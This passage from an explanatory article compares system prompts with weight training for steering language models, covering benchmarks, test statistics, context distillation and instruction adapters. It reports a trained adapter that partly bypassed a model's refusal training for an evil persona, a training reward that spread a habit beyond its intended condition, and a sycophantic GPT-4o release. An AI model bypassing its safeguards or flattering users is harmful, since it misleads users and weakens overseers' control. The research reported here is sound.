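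Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, found that changing the general system prompt had no systematic effect. Their benchmark tests how assistants use stored facts about a user. A model fails if it brings up irrelevant facts or lets the user's stored beliefs distort an objective answer. They tested five models with three general prompts, modelled on those of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. GPT-5.2 let users' beliefs distort its answers in 58% of cases with each prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought up irrelevant facts in 38% of cases with two of the prompts and in 50% with the third.

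This part of the study used only 50 cases per category, so even the difference between 38% and 50% could be due to chance. Some models also failed in every case with the main prompt, so another prompt could not do worse. The result rules out a large, consistent effect of the general prompt, but not a drop of a few points like the one in Claude Code.

Specific instructions about memory changed how models used stored facts. A prompt that told models to ignore these facts by default reduced misuse, but models also ignored facts that would have helped. A second prompt, optimised by an automatic search, balanced these two effects better by telling models to judge whether each fact was relevant. Most of its benefit came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other three models still deferred to users' beliefs at high rates.

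### Testing an edit before release

The simplest way to test a line in a prompt is to run the same questions with and without it. This can miss a cause if two lines have similar effects. The homework tutor's prompt, for example, limits questions to 25 words and all replies to 60. If short replies make the tutor's help worse, removing either limit alone may change little, because the other still keeps many replies short. The developer could then wrongly conclude that neither limit does any harm, although removing both would reveal the problem.

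Testing every combination of prompt lines is rarely practical. With 12 lines, removing one at a time takes 13 versions of the prompt, including the full one, while testing all combinations takes 2¹², or 4,096. A reasonable compromise is to remove related lines together, such as everything about length, and to test lines individually only if removing the group has an effect.

If a line has an effect, the developer should also test several paraphrases of it. If five wordings of a word limit all lower accuracy, the limit itself is probably the cause, but if only one does, the problem is probably its phrasing, and another wording may fix it. Anthropic's new rules do not mention paraphrases, so the company might drop a useful instruction because one wording of it tested badly.

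The test questions also have to cover what the edit could damage. For an instruction about tone, that includes angry and hateful messages. The developer should repeat the tests on every model that will receive the prompt, because the same sentence can affect one model three times as much as another.

A gradual release can reveal problems that these tests miss. The developer randomly assigns a small share of users to the new prompt and compares them with the others over the same period. This would have helped Anthropic, whose three changes reached different users at different times and together looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Each user should keep the same prompt throughout a conversation, because replies written under one prompt influence later replies written under another. The developer should also score a sample of the conversations, because OpenAI's trial showed that users'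 approval is not a sufficient measure.

### How many trials a test needs

Small drops in quality are hard to detect. Suppose the tutor handles 70% of test conversations well with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. The number of independent trials needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from a significance level of 5%, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the drop if it is real. With 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4311 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 trials per version.

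With only 200 trials per version, the test would detect a drop from 70% to 67% about 10% of the time, so a result of "no regressions" would be very weak evidence that performance hadn't dropped. If the 3% drop were relative (from 70% to 67.9%), the test would need about 7,600 trials per version. Detecting a larger drop, from 70% to 60%, would take about 350.

Using the same questions for both versions usually reduces the number, because only questions whose result changes provide evidence of a difference. The formula for such a paired test is roughly

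n = 7.84 × d / (p₁ − p₂)²

where d is the share of questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. For the drop from 70% to 67%, it gives these numbers:

| Questions whose result changes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 440 |
| 10% | 870 |
| 20% | 1,740 |
| 43% | 3,750 |

In the last row, the two versions' results are unrelated, so pairing saves nothing. A developer can first estimate d from a small trial.

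Replies to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so asking each question many times can't replace asking more questions. With one reply per case, Llama 4 Maverick used irrelevant facts in 32% of cases in *PersistBench*. With three replies per case, it did so at least once in 59% of cases. If the replies had been independent, the second figure would have been 69%. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole cases, each with all its replies.

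The usual correction for this is

effective trials = n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

with n questions, m replies to each, and a correlation of r between replies to the same question. If r is 0.5, five replies to each of 500 questions are worth about 830 independent trials instead of 2,500.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

A prompt that passes these tests on one model can still fail on its successor, just as old requests to be concise can make GPT-6.2 Astra's replies too short. Suppose a model writes about 80 words when the prompt allows 60, so the developer lowers the limit to 45, which brings replies down to the intended 60. A new model that follows instructions better will keep to 45 words, so it has to leave something out and may drop the question to the student.

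Even models from the same company can respond differently to the same prompt lines. In the test by Sturgeon and colleagues, the gap between the autonomy and direct prompts was 16.9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The length limits in Claude Code illustrate the opposite risk, that an instruction written for a new model also affects older ones. Anthropic added the limits to prepare for the verbosity of Opus 4.7, but they also applied to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This mismatch does not fully explain the harm, because the evaluation showed the same 3% drop for Opus 4.7.

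Ashley (2026), in *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, reports that later in 2026 Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its Claude 5 models and found no measurable loss on its internal coding evaluations. Many of the old lines had probably become unnecessary, although some may never have helped. Ashley compares such prompts to technical debt because customers have to rebuild their own prompts and supporting files with each release. Some of the deleted lines may still have been useful in ways the evaluations missed. Coding evaluations may not measure tone or rare failures, and Anthropic's evaluations had missed a regression in the same product that April.

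When the tutor's developer changes models, a sensible start is to run the old test questions on the new model with no system prompt, with the original three rules, and with the current long prompt. If the three rules do as well as the long prompt, the developer can start from them and restore only the lines that improve the results. To test the rules against leaks, the developer should also rerun the questions with simulated students who press for the answer.

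## Fixing behaviour in the prompt or in the weights

In November 2025, ChatGPT started to mention goblins more often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 and increased even more with GPT-5.4. The company traced the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose. Its system prompt described a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and OpenAI had also rewarded its models during training for replies that suited the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other replies to the same problem.

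Responses with the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. The remaining third of mentions came from responses without the prompt, even though the reward applied only with it. During training, mentions grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If they tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy samples, they might also triple from 0.01% to 0.03% elsewhere. OpenAI also found many mentions of creatures in the instruction-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Developers often reuse a model's replies as training examples, so a habit can keep growing after the reward that started it is removed.

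OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy, so it added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which bans mention of goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

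A developer can use a prompt to correct a habit that came from training, without waiting for the next model. It is unclear how well this worked for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI has not published how often the model mentions goblins with and without the line in its prompt. The case is better evidence that the effects of training spread beyond the condition they were meant for. However, OpenAI does not report the most direct test of this, which would be to retrain a model without the reward.

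### Speed, cost and reach

Any effect of the line in Codex's prompt began with the next reply, whereas changing the weights takes at least hours. Sadrieh needed six to ten hours to train each small model to respond consistently to reworded prompts, using one data-centre GPU for a model of about a billion parameters and four for a model of 8 billion. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that training texts into the weights requires a separate run for each one, which is too slow for interactive use. Information that changes during a conversation, such as how often a student has tried a step, has to go in the prompt.

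A prompt takes little work to write, but the developer pays for the model to read it with every reply. Suppose a system prompt has 2,000 tokens and reading them costs $0.0002. If it costs $1,000 to train and test a model that no longer needs the prompt, the developer recovers that cost after five million replies. A developer who changes the instructions every week would pay the $1,000 again each time. The prompt is therefore cheaper when the model has few users or the instructions change often.

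Prompts are also easier to undo than training. OpenAI published a short command that starts Codex without the goblin lines in its prompt, for users who want the creatures back. To undo training, a company has to restore the earlier weights, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. This also removes any improvements from the same update, and it can't remove a habit from other models already trained on the faulty model's replies.

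A line in Codex's prompt affects only Codex, while a change to the weights affects every product that uses the model. This wider reach helps if the fault appears in all of those products, but if it appears in only one, the change could make the others worse.

### Training a model to ignore wording

The simplest way to train against prompt sensitivity is to use more than one template per task. In PAFT, a 2025 method that Sadrieh describes, a commercial model paraphrases a task's prompt many times, and training switches to a different paraphrase every few steps. The correct answers stay the same, so relying on one wording doesn't help the model.

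Sadrieh compared several such methods on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training each on 48 datasets and testing it on 11 others with different kinds of tasks. Mixing all the templates at random gave the highest accuracy on three models, and PAFT's schedule did so on one. Random mixing scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than training on a single template. On the two smallest models, using more templates also made the answers to individual questions more stable, though each added template helped less than the one before. Choosing templates carefully was no substitute for mixing them, because the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of the datasets.

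Other methods penalise inconsistency directly. PPCL, from 2024, adds a consistency loss. It runs the same question through several templates and compares the model's average probabilities for the tokens of the answer. For two templates with probabilities p and q, the penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = (p + q)/2

If "yes" has a probability of 90% with one template and 50% with the other, and "no" has the rest, the penalty is 0.10. If "yes" has 90% with both, the penalty is 0. The penalty is also 0 when both templates give the same wrong answer, so training still needs the usual loss for correct answers.

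CoIN, also from 2024, works on hidden states instead of probabilities. Its contrastive loss pulls together the states for one question in two templates and pushes apart the states for different questions:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between two versions of the same question, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different question, and τ sets how sharply the loss separates them. One of these different questions uses the same template as the original, so the model cannot reduce the loss by grouping prompts that merely look alike.

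Neither method transferred well. PPCL had the best results on Llama-3.1-8B, but on both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. On the Llama models, it made the probabilities agree across templates for the training tasks, but most of that agreement disappeared on new tasks. CoIN was steadier, but random mixing or another simple arrangement of the templates always did at least as well.

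Sadrieh found a likely reason for CoIN's weakness. The loss acts on the hidden state at the end of the correct answer, and training did bring the states for different versions of a question closer together there. It hardly did so at the end of the prompt, where the model starts writing. When Sadrieh moved the loss to that position in the two smallest models, the gap in similarity between matching and different questions rose from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 in both, but accuracy fell by 0.4 points in one and 4.4 in the other. Similar hidden states may accompany stable answers without causing them. Sadrieh could not tune either method thoroughly, so better settings might still improve them.

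### Merging conflicting gradients

Sadrieh's own methods change how the model learns from several templates at once. For each template, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Training usually averages these gradients, but in Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite directions for 57% of the weights, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth.

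Conflicts affected 57% of the weights, well below the 94% expected if the five templates had completely random directions. The templates mostly agreed on the overall direction, but they still cancelled part of each other's effect.

Prompt-TIES deals with the conflicts in three steps. It first sets the smallest 20% of the values in each template's gradient to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the positive and negative values separately and picks the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages only the values with that sign. If four templates give a weight the values 3, 2, 1 and −4, a plain average is 0.5. The positive values total 6 and the negative value is only 4 in size, so Prompt-TIES averages the positive values and gets 2. Prompt-DARE differs only in the first step, where it drops values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

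On the two small models, where Sadrieh trained all the weights, both methods nearly halved the variance in scores between templates for the same question. One model lost some accuracy, and the other became more accurate than with any other method. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that uses fewer resources by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The conflicts were just as common in these larger models, but comparing signs one value at a time may not work for such matrices.

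The main measure may also make these methods look more effective than they are. It leaves out questions that a model gets wrong with every template, to avoid counting total failure as stability. But if training turns a question with mixed results into one that is always wrong, the question drops out and the average variance falls. One of Sadrieh's six examples from Prompt-TIES is such a question. Prompt sensitivity also remained large. Across all the methods, the gap between the best and worst templates was 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model.

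### Training a model to follow its system prompt

A model that is insensitive to wording is of little use to a developer unless it also follows instructions. Mu and colleagues therefore trained models to follow their system prompts, using a dataset called RealGuardrails. They collected 1,850 system prompts that people had written for real assistants. For each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules and wrote about five user messages that fitted them and about five that conflicted with them. GPT-4o, with access to tools such as web search, then answered all 18,497 messages.

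The researchers mixed these answers with other data for instruction tuning. For preference training, they paired nearly 10,000 of GPT-4o's answers with worse ones from a small Mistral model and again added other data. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in per cent, with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for comparison:

| Test | Before | Instruction tuning | Both stages | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
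| Realistic system prompts | 47.3 | 50.6 | 66.9 | 64.4 |
| Distracting examples of other tasks | 61.9 | 29.2 | 81.0 | 48.2 |
| Rules in games and security tasks | 54.9 | 78.7 | 83.2 | 80.2 |
| Guarding an access code | 55.5 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 71.8 |
| Checkable constraints | 66.2 | 64.3 | 83.8 | 77.0 |

The model improved on every test after both instruction tuning and preference training. Instruction tuning alone used good examples of following a system prompt, yet it more than halved the model's resistance to distraction, which is part of doing so. The score also fell in two other Llama models that had already been instruction-tuned. Most of the new data consisted of single exchanges, while half of the distracting examples were spread over many turns, which may explain part of the drop. Preference training alone raised the distraction score to 83.3 but lowered the score for guarding the access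 code to 46.9.

GPT-4o wrote the answers the model learned from and also judged about half of the replies, so some of the gain on realistic prompts may come from GPT-4o favouring a style like its own. This cannot explain the gains on tests scored by a program.

The trained model still broke the rules in a third of the realistic cases, and did especially badly when the system prompt included a list of banned words. Distracting examples became more effective as their number grew from 5 to 20 over several turns. In a separate test, Mu and colleagues added up to 20 if-then rules to the system prompt of an adventure game. The success rates of five models, including o3-mini, fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, even though no user tried to make them break any.

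OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini with its instruction hierarchy method, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2024. This method combines instruction tuning and training on human feedback to teach a model which messages take priority when system, user and tool messages conflict. Mu's small model scored higher than GPT-4o mini on all five tests, though two of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's current chain of command ranks instructions in a similar way.

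### Moving a prompt into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were present. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes permanent instructions, such as safety prompts, as prime candidates for this, because they would otherwise have to stay in the context for as long as the product is in use.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use two copies of a model. The student gets a question without the system prompt and writes a reply. The teacher gets the question, the system prompt and the student's reply, and computes how probable each next token would have been with the prompt in place. Training then changes the student's weights to reduce

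loss = average over tokens of KL( student(· | x, y) ‖ teacher(· | c, x, y) )

where x is the question, c is the system prompt, and y is what the student has written so far. In older versions of context distillation, the student learned from replies the teacher had written. When such a student makes a mistake of its own, it is in a situation that its training never covered. In the new version, it learns from its own replies, mistakes included.

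The researchers tested the method with a system prompt for medical multiple-choice questions. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model | No prompt | Prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The trained models did better without the prompt than the original models did with it. Their training questions came from the same collection as the test questions, so some of the gain probably comes from familiarity with the questions and the answer format. A developer can't expect every instruction to work better when it is trained into the weights than when it is written in the prompt.

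Ye and colleagues also tested whether training models on advice for mathematics problems or simple games changed how well they followed unrelated instructions. The score of Qwen3-1.7B fell from 67.3% to about 65% with the older method and stayed within a point of its starting value with the new one. Narrow training therefore does not have to do much harm elsewhere, but the result depends on the method, and a single test of formatting and similar constraints could not have detected something like the goblins.

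A different side effect appears when the developer leaves the old prompt in place. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, put the prompt back after distillation and found that accuracy fell in 8 of 14 setups. With the prompt, models got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without it. Distillation controls only the model's behaviour without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can change in any way. Adding a penalty for differences between the model's behaviour with and without the prompt reduced these reversals in 12 of the 14 setups, by an average of 7.2 percentage points.

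### An adapter that strengthens instructions

A developer can also strengthen an instruction without changing the model's weights. In classifier-free guidance, the software runs the model twice for every token, once with the instruction and once without, and exaggerates the difference between the logits:

u = u_without + α · (u_with − u_without)

At α = 1, this is ordinary prompting. In the earliest tutor example, a ban on stating the answer lowered the logit of "x" by 4, from 2 to −2, while "What" stayed at 1. The strength α then has this effect:

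| α | Probability of a leaked answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.1% |

Mu and colleagues found that guidance improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on all five of their tests, though it added little after they had trained the model. The main drawback of guidance is that it requires running the model twice.

*DIAL* (2026) describes a small trained adapter that imitates guidance in a single run of the model. During training, the model writes replies with the adapter attached, and the adapter learns to match the probabilities that guidance would produce at various strengths. In use, the adapter receives the instruction separately from the prompt and adjusts the hidden state at one layer before the model generates each token. The adapter for Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model, has 20.6 million parameters, about 0.2% of the model's size. It took four GPU-hours to train and slows generation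 by 1% to 4%. Asked how vaccines work with the instruction "Keep it short", the model wrote 40 words with ordinary prompting. With the adapter, it wrote 144, 40, 26 and 23 words as the strength rose from 0.5 to 2.

Because the adapter acts on every token, its effect should fade less over a conversation than that of a prompt. To test this, the researchers combined ten requests into one conversation and gave the model a theme to work into its replies, such as superheroes. They compared DIAL with a prompt and with a LoRA version of the same training, which read the theme from a line at the start of its first reply. LLM judges scored how clearly each reply expressed the theme, from 0 to 2:

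| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme in the first message | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| LoRA, theme in the first reply | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| DIAL | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 |

Without any instruction, replies at turn 10 scored about 0.16, so by then the prompt had practically no effect. But the comparison puts prompting at a disadvantage, because the instruction was in the first user message rather than in a system prompt, and a model could reasonably have applied it to the first request only. The sudden drop at turn 2 fits that explanation better than it fits gradual drift. The LoRA result also shows that a trained behaviour does not necessarily persist. This model had learned to respond to a line of text, and the later replies did not begin with that line.

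When the researchers repeated the theme in every message, the prompt scored 1.27 at turn 10, compared with 0.69 for DIAL. The prompt and DIAL together scored 1.62, the highest result. Training DIAL on longer conversations, at three times the cost, also largely solved the problem. Its combined score for theme, relevance and fluency stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 through all ten turns, about as good as the repeated prompt's 1.34 at turn 10. A developer who can resend a short instruction with each message gets most of the benefit without training anything.

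The adapter was much weaker at exact constraints. On a set of prompts with checkable instructions, Gemma-2-9B followed all of them 73% of the time with prompting, 54% with DIAL alone at full strength, and 77% with both. DIAL alone almost always failed when a particular word had to appear in a particular place.

### Trained and prompted characters

Character training gives a model a personality through its weights, while a prompted persona exists only as text in the context. OpenAI used both for ChatGPT's Nerdy personality. The prompt stopped affecting ChatGPT as soon as a user switched to another personality, but the effect of the training reward persisted. Prompted personas have the opposite problem of fading over a long conversation, as the persona of the simulated student with ADHD did.

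*DIAL* directly compares a prompt with a trained adapter on short replies, using seven personas that were not in the adapter's training data. In Gemma-2-9B, the average persona score was 12 out of 100 without any instruction, 91.4 with the adapter at strength 2, and 92.5 with a prompt. Within a single reply, at least, a prompt can express a character as strongly as the adapter. The argument for training depends on longer conversations, which this test did not cover.

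The stronger settings also had drawbacks. In Phi-4-14B, reply coherence fell from about 92 to 72 out of 100. When a prompt assigned this model an evil persona, it refused and scored 0. When the adapter supplied the same persona and the prompt did not mention it, the score reached 24.4, so the adapter had partly bypassed the model's refusal training. A filter that checks only prompts would not have detected this.

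### Combining the two

Training and prompting do different things, and each can make the other more effective. In the Pink Elephant experiment, a ban on one subject had no effect until the model received preference training. Mu's training made system prompts in general more effective. When the instruction stayed in the prompt, DIAL at strength 1 improved on prompting alone in five of six models, by between 2 and 12 points, though only three of these gains were clearly larger than chance.

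A prompt also makes a good prototype, because the developer can write an instruction, test it and change it within a day. It is much better to find a mistake in the instruction at this stage than after training. Once the wording has stayed the same for some months, context distillation can train its effect into the weights using only the prompt and a supply of questions, without human-written answers.

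For the homework tutor, this suggests dividing the rules by how often they change. The rule to ask one short question at a time applies to nearly every reply to a request for help, so a developer who runs an open model could train it in. The solution to the current problem, the number of attempts and the exception for a student who is stuck have to stay in the prompt. Fine-tuned tutors have leaked answers, so training alone is not a reliable safeguard, and the ban on giving the final value should stay in the prompt too.

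After training, the developer should test the prompt again, as for any new model, because the full prompt may now do harm, as in Wang's experiment. Prompt edits can also have side effects, as Claude Code's word limits did, but after training the developer has to look for them in more places. If the same model also writes weekly reports for parents or answer keys for teachers, the developer should test those too, because a model that has learned to answer every request with a guiding question might do so when a teacher needs the answers.
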